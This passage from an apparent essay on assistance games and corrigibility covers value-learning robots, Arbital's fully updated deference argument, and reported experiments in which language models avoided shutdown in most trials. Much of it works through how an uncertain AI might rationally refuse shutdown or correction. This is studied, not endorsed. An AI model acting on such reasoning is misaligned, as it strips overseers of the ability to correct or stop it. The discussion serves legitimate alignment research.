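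The simulations used ten actions and ten features, with β = 2 and with weights and feature values drawn from bell curves. The robot had no prior and used the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that would have made the orders so far most probable. As orders accumulated, its advantage rose towards the highest possible value, and its obedience fell until it followed the owner only when her order was the best available action. When the owner was more error-prone, the robot eventually gained a larger advantage but took longer to reach it, because each order was weaker evidence.

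### Multiplying the odds

The reason for the decline is easier to see with two candidate goals than with ten continuous weights. Take the action from the off-switch game that is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and let the robot start at p = 0.6 that it is good. The odds are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(signal | good) / P(signal | bad)

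The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A signal that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 when it favours the action and 1/4 when it doesn't. The last column of the table shows how much the robot gains by waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time instead of acting at once.

| Agreeing signals so far | Odds | Probability that the action is good | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
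| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.96 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 96 | 0.99 | −0.4 |

After one signal, this human's refusal would still change the robot's mind. A second signal takes the robot past 0.95, the point at which it stops deferring to her.

Signals will sometimes disagree. If the action really is good, then on average four signals in five multiply the odds by 4 and the fifth divides them by 4, so n signals typically multiply the odds by about 4^(0.6n). Ten signals typically multiply them by roughly 4,000. If each signal is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and ten signals typically multiply the odds by only 1.5² = 2.25. Reaching the threshold takes about three signals in the first case and about 31 in the second. Milli and colleagues saw this slower learning with error-prone owners. In their model, if the two goals disagree about which of two actions is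 better, and the difference in value between the actions is d under each goal, one order multiplies the odds by exp(d/β). At β = 2, an order is right 80% of the time when d is about 2.8.

These figures assume that the signals are independent. If the second only repeats the first, as when the owner says the same thing twice, the odds should stay at 6. A robot that counts both signals will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

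### Why further questions lose value

The last column of the table turns negative because the robot, like Rob with the hotel, has to do as the human says if it waits. If it could hear her answer and then decide for itself, the answer would be worth zero after two signals, because the robot would act whether she approved or refused. Her approval would raise its probability to nearly 1, and her refusal would lower it to 0.56, which is still high enough for the robot to act.

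Recent work on language-model assistants uses both ways of judging a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a clarifying question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's true goal. REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), builds on assistance games and accounts for what the user loses by reading questions, writing answers or getting the wrong help. Only the first approach could favour asking the suitcase's owner which ski resort she has chosen. The second seems closer to what a user would want, though an assistant using it will stop asking questions sooner.

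*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that learns to imitate a person instead of inferring her goal, and proves that this agent's requests for her help also rapidly become less frequent.

The robot can't save time by becoming certain now, because it can foresee only part of what it will learn. Starting from 0.6, it should give a 40% chance to two favourable signals (ending at 0.96), a 32% chance to one of each (back at 0.60) and a 28% chance to two unfavourable ones (ending at 0.09). The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.60, the same as its starting estimate. The drone's beliefs had the same property, and any coherent agent's must, because an agent that expects the evidence to raise its estimate should already have raised it. The robot can therefore predict that it will probably become surer, but not in which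 direction.

Someone who knows whether the action is good can predict which way the robot's probability will tend to move. If the action is good, the robot's probability that it is good will rise from 0.60 to 0.74 on average after one signal. Before switching the robot on, a designer can calculate that it has a 40% chance of no longer deferring after two signals, and the robot can do the same calculation.

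### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot with extra features that had no bearing on the owner's reward was more obedient than one with the correct list and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the owner would have been better off with a robot that just followed orders.

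A likely explanation is that the robot attributes whatever it cannot represent to human error. Suppose the owner orders instant coffee whenever the baby is asleep, because the grinder is loud. A robot with no feature for noise will try to explain her orders by strength, temperature and waiting time, and will treat the instant coffee as a mistake. More data then makes it more confident in weights that leave out noise, which she cares about. Superfluous features make the robot less confident, because it has more weights to estimate and more ways to explain a surprising order. The paper recommends giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

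How the robot estimates the weights also affects its behavior. A robot that uses maximum likelihood follows the owner's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best, provided the designers set a large enough cap on the size of the weights. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient at that step. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its posterior, may reject a reasonable first order because of its prior. Its behavior also changes if the designers get β wrong, while the maximum-likelihood robot's does not.

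This first-order obedience gives the robot a way to check its own model. Milli and colleagues have it follow the first ten orders without question. For each one, the robot checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the actions often differ, the list of features is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The check is an example of what the paper calls policy mixing, in which the robot sometimes obeys blindly and sometimes acts on its estimate, with the share of blind obedience shrinking to zero over time.

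Carey describes a fault that the check would miss. The human repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot treat both as a single action, which it always carries out as the worse one. The robot records the human as always choosing the action it predicted, so it concludes that its model is excellent and performs the worse action at every step. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down. The check can't reveal this error because it compares the robot's model with the robot's own record of the orders, and the error affects both. A later section covers convergence on a false candidate.

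### Goals that stay tied

Evidence can distinguish two goals only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If both goals predict the same behaviour, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them never change.

The maximum-likelihood robot is indifferent to β because of a tie of this sort. The owner's orders depend only on the weights divided by β, so an owner with strong preferences who makes many mistakes gives the same orders, equally often, as one with mild preferences who makes few. The robot can't learn which she is, however many orders it observes. This is usually harmless, because doubling every weight leaves the best action unchanged, but it would matter if the robot had to weigh her wishes against another person's.

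Other ties cause no trouble until circumstances change. Suppose a robot shops for someone who always orders organic vegetables from a shop where everything organic also comes from local farms. She may care that the vegetables are organic or that they are local. If the robot initially assigned a probability of 0.6 to "organic" and 0.4 to "local", those probabilities will be unchanged after a thousand orders.

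This problem came up in the discussion under *IRL in General Environments*, an online post about inverse reinforcement learning. One participant said that if the data can't identify the utility function, a Bayesian agent won't become certain of it even with unlimited data. A graduate student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed, but asked why an agent would need to be certain of the utility function if it is certain of the policy, that is, of what to do. The first participant replied that perhaps they didn't disagree about anything.

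Whether the shopping robot should ask its owner a question depends on what the shop sells. As long as the organic produce is also the local produce, the robot knows what to buy, and asking would waste the owner's time. When the shop starts to sell imported organic carrots next to local ones grown with pesticides, the robot knows no more about this choice than it did on its first day. Asking becomes useful again, and one fairly reliable answer would greatly reduce the robot's uncertainty about which the owner prefers. The danger is that the robot doesn't notice that the situation is new, or that its designers dropped one of the two goals because it had never changed what the robot bought.

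Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018 that some ties between possible explanations of a person's behaviour remain even if observers see the person's policy in many environments. Behaviour results from a reward together with a way of planning, and observers cannot uniquely separate the two. At the extreme, someone who perfectly pursues a goal acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst means to it, though the two would want very different things from an assistant. Only an assumption about how people plan can favour one explanation, and the designers have to supply it in the human model. The next section discusses what an agent should do with uncertainty it cannot resolve.

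### Helping someone who is still learning

In all these calculations the human already knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot-machine levers that pay out at different unknown rates. In each round the human suggests a lever, the robot decides which one to pull, and the human sees the payout. The robot sees her suggestions but not the payouts.

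If she knows which lever is best and only occasionally slips, the robot can pull the one she has suggested most often. The chance that a worse lever is ahead after t suggestions is at most exp(−t(√f − √g)²), where f and g are the rates at which she suggests the best lever and the worse one. With rates of 80% and 20%, this bound is exp(−0.2t), which is 14% after ten suggestions and 2% after twenty. The robot can expect to make no more than five mistakes, however long the game lasts.

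This changes if she is still learning what she likes, because her early choices are then weak evidence of her preferences. Chan and colleagues simulated humans using five learning strategies to choose among four levers. For three of the strategies, a robot that wrongly assumed the human already knew the best lever had less accurate beliefs about the payout rates after seeing five choices than before it saw any.

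They then trained robots to help over 50 rounds. One simulated human usually picked the lever with the best record so far, but occasionally chose at random. A robot with the right model of her increased her total payout by 2.13, while a robot that assumed she was an expert reduced it by 3.95. For four of the five strategies, a robot that assumed expertise was worse than no robot. The easiest human to help stayed with a lever that had just paid and otherwise switched at random. This strategy does poorly alone, but each choice shows the robot whether the last pull paid. With a robot's help, she earned only 3.5 less than she would have by always pulling the best lever, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best unaided strategy.

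In a variant where the robot could either pull a lever or let the human pull one, the trained robot first tried the levers so that she could learn about them, then let her choose while it watched, and finally pulled the lever it judged best for the remaining rounds. It stopped consulting her without being programmed to, because stopping was the best plan once it had learned enough from her choices. All the humans in these experiments were simulated by short programs, a limitation noted in the paper.

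### An assistant with 10^400 possible goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400, set in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can't see the blueprint or exchange messages with her, but it can watch her and place or break blocks itself. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses a point for each incorrect one.

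There are too many possible goals for exact Bayesian updating, so a neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and outputs, for each location in the grid, a probability for each of ten block types. It also predicts the person's next action. A planning algorithm uses both predictions to compare possible moves. The human model was based on 18 recorded building sessions with five people, with some planning ability added so that it would build about as fast as they did.

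Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to use the same reward to learn both how to predict the house and how to build it. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best-tuned version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

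A version of AssistanceZero without memory did not help, which suggests that the benefit came from combining evidence over many steps. The predictor's outputs also tended to resemble the houses in its most recent training data. The final design penalises sharp changes in predictions between rounds of training. Without this penalty, the assistant did 18% of the building rather than 25%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people each build a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate that expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the human expert 4.0 and the imitator 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it took corrections. When it had built something wrongly and the person broke one or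 two of the blocks, it removed the other wrong ones itself. It could learn this much from a single correction partly because the game is favourable to a value learner. Its candidates included every possible arrangement of blocks, and the person could see the right one.

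## Three candidate goals: what the agent does once it has learned all it can

The shopping robot could go for years without knowing whether its owner cared about organic vegetables or local ones. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment, considers an agent that expects to learn much more and can foresee where its learning will end. An agent is fully updated once it has taken in all the evidence about its goal that it expects to get. The article argues that an agent with a badly chosen meta-goal will, once fully updated, resist correction as firmly as one that had a single goal from the start, and that it has reason to resist much earlier.

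The article challenges the hope that uncertainty about its goal will make an AI accept shutdown. People who try to switch off an AI usually think that it has the wrong goal and that they can do better without it. If the AI is unsure of its goal and believes that people know more about what that goal is, it may reason the same way and agree.

### Six options

An AI assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. They differ enough that no single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that people know which one is true, in the sense that they tend to act in ways that score fairly well on it. It begins to lean towards U₁ and starts work, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. Given its assumptions, they would be unlikely to do this if U₁ were true, so it drops U₁ and divides its confidence equally between U₂ and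 U₃.

Arbital describes the AI's options in symbols, but made-up numbers make them easier to compare. Suppose the AI could score at most 100 by the true utility function. An outcome designed for a wrong function scores −30, and the best compromise between U₂ and U₃ scores 40 by either. People left to themselves score 60, because they are less capable than the AI but know what they are aiming for. If the AI finds out which function is true before it acts, it scores 95, losing 5 to the delay.

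| Option | If U₂ is true | If U₃ is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep optimising U₁ | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | −30 | 35 |
| Switch to U₃ | −30 | 100 | 35 |
| Optimise the 50:50 mixture | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then optimise | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the AI had only the first five options, it would shut down. It prefers this to acting on the mixture whenever

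½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where m is the AI's best compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were true. Here that is 40 against 60. The AI can therefore consider people much less capable than itself and still give way to them, because they will aim at one target while it has to split the difference.

A longer list of candidates usually lowers the score people need to be worth deferring to. If fully achieving any one goal would take all the available resources, an equal split among n goals scores 100/n by each of them. People then have to score more than 50 with two goals, but only more than 1 with a hundred. Arbital also gives a case where the condition fails. If the only candidates are "make paperclips" and "make staples", a universe filled half with each scores 50 by either goal, and nothing people are likely to do would score close to that.

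The sixth option beats all the others. The robot in the off-switch game could learn about its goal only by letting the human decide, but this AI can learn by watching people or asking them, and it learns more if it keeps running. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this exception. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that an agent's deference depends on where it can get information as well as how well calibrated it is.

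The AI can prefer to refuse shutdown even if it is not confident that it will learn anything. Suppose it succeeds with probability s and otherwise settles for the compromise. Refusing is then worth 95s + 40(1 − s), which exceeds the 60 it would get from shutting down once s passes about 0.36. If it could still shut itself down after failing, refusing would be worth 95s + 60(1 − s), and any chance of success would be enough as long as waiting lost almost no value.

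Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument as a comic dialogue. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers point out that it will never be sure of the colour if it goes ahead. If it lets them switch it off, they will fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The AI asks them their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

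### Resisting before the learning is done

The sixth option begins with avoiding shutdown now, so the AI doesn't defer even while it is still ignorant. At 50:50 on whether it will end up with U₂ or U₃, the AI can tell that it will do better in either case if it is still running.

Arbital generalizes the point. If people can predict that the AI would want to run things without human interference after seeing all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too. As with the household robot, a coherent agent can't expect its estimates to shift in a direction it can already predict, so it should already hold the view it expects to hold later. It will then be only as cooperative as it would be if it had finished learning.

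This equivalence seems right about the off switch but overstated for the rest of the AI's behavior. An AI that is still unsure between U₂ and U₃ has a reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps that an AI with a single goal from the start lacks. The argument also assumes that the agent can plan that far ahead and keep people away from the switch. A household robot that can't keep people away has only the first five options, even if it can plan that far ahead.

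### Uncertainty that nothing can resolve

The sixth option works because the AI can learn which function is true. Arbital finds that a designer who tried to make this impossible to learn would undermine the AI's reason for deferring. The AI defers only if it believes that people would act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ is true, and in that case it can learn which is true from what they do.

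Suppose instead that people would behave the same way in both cases and still score 60. Then a single outcome is worth 60 by both U₂ and U₃. An AI more capable than people could bring about that outcome itself, so its best compromise would be worth at least 60, not 40, and it would gain nothing by shutting down.

The AI may still be uncertain about its goal when it expects no further evidence. It can then only average over the remaining candidates, like the off-switch robot without the option of waiting. If it is stuck at 50:50 between U₂ and U₃, it will act on ½U₂ + ½U₃ from then on, exactly as if its designers had written that function down.

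In an online discussion of caution in Bayesian agents, one participant proposed replacing "uncertainty" in such arguments with "expected information gain", which is roughly how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. An agent at 50:50 with nothing left to learn has one bit of uncertainty but an expected gain of zero. An agent at 90:10 that is about to hear a reliable answer has more reason to wait, even though it has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because it expects the answer to remove all of it.

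Arbital uses T for the utility function the AI ends up with after it has taken in all the evidence it can reasonably get and averaged over the uncertainty that remains. T depends on the meta-goal and on facts about the world, so the designers settle it when they choose the meta-goal, though neither they nor the AI yet knows what it is.

### Correcting the meta-goal

If T is what people want, nobody needs to correct the AI. The Arbital article agrees, and adds that with the right meta-goal, designers could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. They could make it careful by telling it true facts, such as that the world is fragile and that it will do better if it waits a month before trying anything large. The article also says that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but that by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule of this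 kind that survived criticism.

Suppose the programmers then discover their mistake. People want a fourth function, U₄, to which the AI gives a probability of zero, so the programmers ask to install a new meta-goal that would lead to it. The AI scores the request by its present meta-goal. An outcome designed for U₄ is worth about −30 by U₂ or U₃, while carrying on is worth 95. The AI has the same reason to refuse that a paperclip maximiser has to refuse a change to staples, and that the drone had to refuse its engineer. By these figures, the AI would even prefer to shut down permanently, which is worth 60, than accept the correction.

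The value of 60 for shutdown may be too low. A commenter pointed out that people who shut an AI down would probably build another, perhaps a repaired version of the same one, rather than carry on without one. If the AI expects its successor to pursue the true function and reach 93 after the delay, it gains only 2 by refusing, and a small risk or drawback to resisting would be enough to make it accept shutdown. If it expects the successor to have a meta-goal that leads to U₄, it values shutdown at −30 and resists harder. So expecting a replacement makes the AI more cooperative only if it approves of the replacement's meta-goal.

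A difference between T and what people want doesn't always lead to conflict. Arbital lists exceptions. For example, the same outcome may be best by both standards, or the AI may have a limited task that leaves most of the world alone. The AI may also judge that its plans are good enough for people not to object, or that the difference is too small to be worth a fight.

### When the refusal is in people's interest

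One defender of assistance games argued in 2022 that this example mixes up two problems. The first is a prior that gives the true function zero probability. This is a design mistake that would ruin any value learner, and advocates of the approach have always required a prior that includes the truth. The second is an AI that refuses to shut down even when its prior does include the truth. It refuses because it believes it can do better for people than they can do for themselves. If it is right, people get 95 instead of 60 and should be glad it refused. Otherwise, it has made a mistake about the world, and more capable systems should make fewer of those.

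The first half of this reply seems correct. The second half is weaker because, as someone objected in the discussion that followed, the meta-goal partly determines what counts as a mistake. An AI that gives U₄ no probability is doing well by its own standard, so becoming more capable would not help it discover an error.

How sure would designers have to be before they could do without the off switch? Let q be the probability that the true function is among the candidates, and suppose that an AI pursuing a wrong one to the end would be a catastrophe worth −1,000 to people. Refusal is then better for people on average only if

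95q − 1,000(1 − q) > 60

which requires q to be above roughly 0.97. The AI makes the same calculation with q = 1, since it gives no probability to anything outside its set. It can therefore be entirely rational by its own lights and still refuse when its designers, using the same payoffs, would want it to stop.

The defender suggested that a suitable prior is at least easy to describe. The Solomonoff prior gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. A sceptical reader asked how the agent would update this prior. If a program claims to output the true utility of any situation, the agent needs to know how probable its camera images would be if the program were right. This again requires a human model, which the prior does not provide even though it includes every computable hypothesis.

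Another reader asked why anyone would put such a prior into a very capable agent instead of first updating it and inspecting the learned preferences. The reply was to do that as far as possible, but to leave some uncertainty in the deployed system because nobody can finish the updating beforehand.

The defender did not claim to have shown that uncertainty about goals is a promising approach. In the 2022 argument, the trouble comes from a wrong prior and from competition, since developers may select systems more for getting things done than for having accurate beliefs. The argument does not settle whether designers can solve either problem.

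### Aligned but not correctable

Shah, who had argued for assistance over ordinary reward learning, does not find fully updated deference very troubling either. He says that if the other difficulties went away, it would be fine for the system to maximise expected utility over the remaining candidates, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. The system would be aligned, meaning that it does what people want, but not corrigible. He compares it to parents whose toddler, in a fit of anger, wishes them dead. Parents who cared only about the child's good would not grant the wish.

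He also thinks people underestimate how long a well-designed assistant would keep learning. A superintelligent one might have a billion years to improve the universe. Spending a thousand of them on one yes-or-no question about its goal would use a millionth of that time, so it would be worth doing if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. People distrust a machine with a fixed goal because they expect to have left something out of the goal, but this machine would have had ample time to find out what was missing.

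All of this depends on a correct human model and a correct set of candidates, which Shah says nobody knows how to specify. He calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He agrees that an assistant without a working off switch leaves less margin for error, since a slightly wrong human model might produce a slightly wrong goal that still ends in disaster. He is not certain it would, because so much evidence shows that people do not want to be murdered that only a very bad model would fail to reflect it. His main reason for not working on such systems is that deep learning engineers shape a program by its behaviour on training examples and don't design its reasoning, so they have no obvious place to put a probability distribution over goals.

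In Christiano's view, uncertainty about the goal does not by itself keep an agent correctable after it has seen all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers think that this is very hard, and they became interested in corrigibility because it might let them avoid the problem. For them, he says, fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty does not let them avoid it. He has argued that inferring a person's goals remains hard even in the "easy" version of the problem, where the learner has unlimited data about that person's behaviour.

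Christiano allows two reasons for optimism. The limit may be far off, or the other difficulties of value learning may be solvable. He reports from a conversation that Russell thinks the problem may well be hard in the limit but hopes cognitive science can keep pace with AI. At each stage, people would then understand human behaviour well enough to be content with machines that optimise the best current guess. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a short-term stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science themselves. He also thinks an agent might learn to be correctable because people want it to be, in which case its deference would not have to come from uncertainty.

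The argument about meta-goals points to a weakness in Russell's hope. Each improvement in cognitive science would have to be added to machines that are already running, and a machine with last year's model of humans may have a reason to keep that model. The plan is safest if people can replace the machines whether or not the machines agree.

### What Russell and Yudkowsky conceded

Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell disputed that learning human values merely moves the problem up a level. He said that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing an algorithm and proving it correct is much better than guessing the digits. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is progress towards an AI that people would never need to stop, but he denied that it is progress towards one they can stop. He argued that if the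 programmers left out a line of code, the finished system would not let them add it.

Russell thought the example misrepresented his proposal. That example requires a prior on which people certainly want paperclips in one of three colours, and he accepted that an AI with a fixed, "known" goal would not want anyone to switch it off. He added that a small error might not matter. If the AI maximises a function that gives people 99.9% of what the true one would, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts.

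That figure measures the error by its consequences, which can be large even when the error in the specification is small, as when a goal has everything right except the line about consent. Yudkowsky expects this sort of case. He believes that for any rule people now know how to state, the average over the remaining candidates will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything humans care about. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's side of the exchange holds up. Otherwise, Russell's does.

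Russell also argued that the off-switch result applies to the sixth option, because it covers any action whose approval is in doubt, and "keep observing" is an action. If observing might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the robot should ask, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object.

This works as long as the AI treats a veto as an informed verdict on the plan. Suppose it explains that it only wants to find out whether U₂ or U₃ is true, and the programmer still reaches for the switch. By the AI's figures, a rational person who understood the plan would let it finish, since 95 is more than 60. So either she doesn't believe the explanation, she is making a mistake, or she wants something that isn't on the list. The AI gives the last possibility zero probability, so it must conclude that she doesn't believe it or is mistaken, and if it thinks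 she is mistaken, it has little reason to obey her. Yudkowsky's own reply was that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well short of certainty. Because the AI can predict this, it will protect itself beforehand.

### Whether a request to stop can be evidence enough

Some defenders think a good reasoner would not stay limited to a bad list of hypotheses. One argues online that if people gave a very confident AI 30 bits of evidence that it should shut down, meaning an event it had given odds of about one in a billion, it should suspect that its list was incomplete and look for new hypotheses. Scientists do something similar when an established theory fails.

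Bayes' rule alone will not produce this. An event with a probability of one in a billion under both U₂ and U₃ leaves the two at 50:50. The agent also needs a rule for detecting when all its candidates have predicted badly, as in Milli and colleagues' check on the first ten orders, and it needs a source of new candidates. Such rules would make the agent more open, but the designers would have to choose them, and an agent satisfied with its present rules might resist changes to them.

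Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is also more hopeful that an agent would comply with a request to shut down. He discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley, according to which an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome from staying on. Thorstad replies that the theorem covers what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, a request to shut down should make an AI think a catastrophe is more likely, especially if people can say how worried they are. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may also care whether it has disobeyed a request, apart from the consequences.

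Under the earlier payoffs, the AI should prefer to shut down if it thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that carrying on would be a catastrophe worth −1,000, so a little evidence could be enough. But carrying on now includes the sixth option. The AI must therefore conclude from the request that staying on merely to learn is dangerous, and that it can't settle the worry by asking what is wrong and then going ahead more carefully. The outcome people fear must also be a catastrophe under at least one of the AI's candidate goals.

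Thorstad argues that anyone who expects resistance must defend the assumption that the AI is badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even after people have stated them emphatically. Arbital's example does assume something like this, since it leaves out the true function. Thorstad's demand is fair, at least for the crudest disasters, because Shah and Christiano both think it unlikely that realistic uncertainty about human wishes would lead an AI to kill everyone. But for subtler errors, which people might notice only after years, a request to stop would be less emphatic and the AI would be more confident.

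Experiments on current language models are only loosely relevant here, because the models are not explicit value learners. Thorstad describes work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told exactly how to shut themselves down, or when told why. The models may have treated the clearer request as better evidence of what the user wanted, or just followed the more specific instruction. Nothing serious was at stake in the tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if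 it expected to lose something important by complying.

Arbital's own, more radical suggestion requires the AI to believe that even its fully updated judgement will be wrong, and that people would do better without it, as measured by the true function. But an agent that learned this would normally correct its judgement and trust the result. Arbital compares this belief to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. Changing his choice in response to the warning doesn't help him, because the warning covers the new choice too. Decision theorists disagree about what he should do, and Arbital offers the puzzle as a direction for research without claiming that it yields a design.

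Other researchers no longer try to derive deference from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) divides an agent's goal into five separate utility functions, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference, much as in the ranking that Benavoli and colleagues use for shutdown instructions. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the single-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and learn the five functions only approximately. Such an agent would still respect the off switch after learning all it could about the task, because its deference does not depend on uncertainty.

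## A block-building robot that becomes certain too soon

The AI with three candidate goals resisted correction because the goal people wanted was missing from its list. A robot can also settle on the wrong goal when the right one is on its list and the person is doing her best to point it out. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can happen in an example with four toy blocks.

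### Two shapes and two moves

A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. She places the first block, but the robot can't tell the shape from it because both shapes begin the same way. The robot places a block on top of it, which is also correct for either shape. Each has one block left. In the wide shape, both remaining blocks go at the side. In the tall shape, one goes at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair gains a point for each correctly placed block and loses a point for each misplaced one.

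Let b be the robot's probability that she wants the wide shape, and suppose it starts at 0.2. The standard robot uses inverse reinforcement learning, so it reads each of her moves as if she were working alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape and worked alone would have only one good move, a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have two equally good moves, so the robot expects her to make each of them half the time. If she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

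P(wide | side) = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

After one move, the robot's belief in the wide shape can't go above 2b/(1 + b), which is one third when b = 0.2. If the robot allows for mistakes, it expects that someone who wants the wide shape will occasionally not choose the side, so choosing it is weaker evidence. Assuming a more rational person therefore brings the belief closer to this limit, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an inference ceiling.

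At one third, the robot expects 0.67 points from putting its own block at the side and 1.33 from putting it on top, so it chooses the top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the wide shape and put its own block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Both of her possible moves therefore lead to the wrong shape, and the same happens whenever b is below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half.

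The robot's belief in the true goal can rise further when the rival goal allows more good moves. If the true goal has k good moves, all of which are also among the rival's m good moves, the belief can rise from a prior of b to mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). For example, if the true goal has one good move and the rival has ten, a prior of 0.2 could rise to 0.71. If the two goals have the same good moves, the robot learns nothing about which goal is true.

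The robot is only two-thirds sure of the tall shape, but its confidence comes too soon because its next block is the last one. If it could skip a turn, the human's next block would settle the matter, since someone who wanted the tall shape would now put it on top. The game doesn't let the robot wait, which is the option that made the off-switch robot deferential. In a longer project the standard robot might still switch to the other shape, because each further move of the same kind would double the odds of that shape, and the third would take its probability past one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot only "short-term incorrigible".

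### Reading a move as a message

The standard robot's mistake is to ignore the fact that she knows it is watching. Like the coffee drinker who pushes the milk away, she may choose a move partly for what it tells the robot. The proposed remedy builds this into the human model in four steps:

1. Imagine a person who works alone.
2. Imagine the standard robot, which reads her moves that way and usually, but not always, picks the better response.
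3. Imagine a second person, who predicts how that robot will respond to each of her moves and chooses the move with the best joint result.
4. Build a robot that assumes it is working with the second person.

The paper's formulas give these average scores for the second person when b is 0.2 and the imagined robot is moderately reliable:

| What she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
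|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and prefers to put her block on top, because that makes the standard robot certain of her goal. The two goals now have different best moves, so the final robot can read a block at the side as "wide" and a block on top as "tall". If it assumes that she always makes her best move, a single block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 1, and it puts its own block at the side.

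The example depends on the imagined robot's occasional mistakes. Without them, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and both rows of the table would be ties. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below one third, the person must become exponentially more reliable as the imagined robot becomes more reliable, or her move will no longer be a clear signal. The signal also weakens as b falls. At b = 0.01, someone who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.017 points by choosing the top. A robot that allows for noisy choices would then change its conclusion only if her moves were about a hundred times as sensitive to differences in score as they would need to be at b = 0.2. The guarantee covers the limiting case of a person who acts on any difference, however small.

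One step settles the goal under two conditions. Each goal must have a best signalling move that no other goal shares, and after making that move the person and robot must still be able to achieve as much as if both had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such games action-separable. They prove that in these games the robot and the person it assumes are playing an optimal pair of strategies, so further rounds of reasoning about each other's thinking would add nothing. Their algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals and the number of moves on each side.

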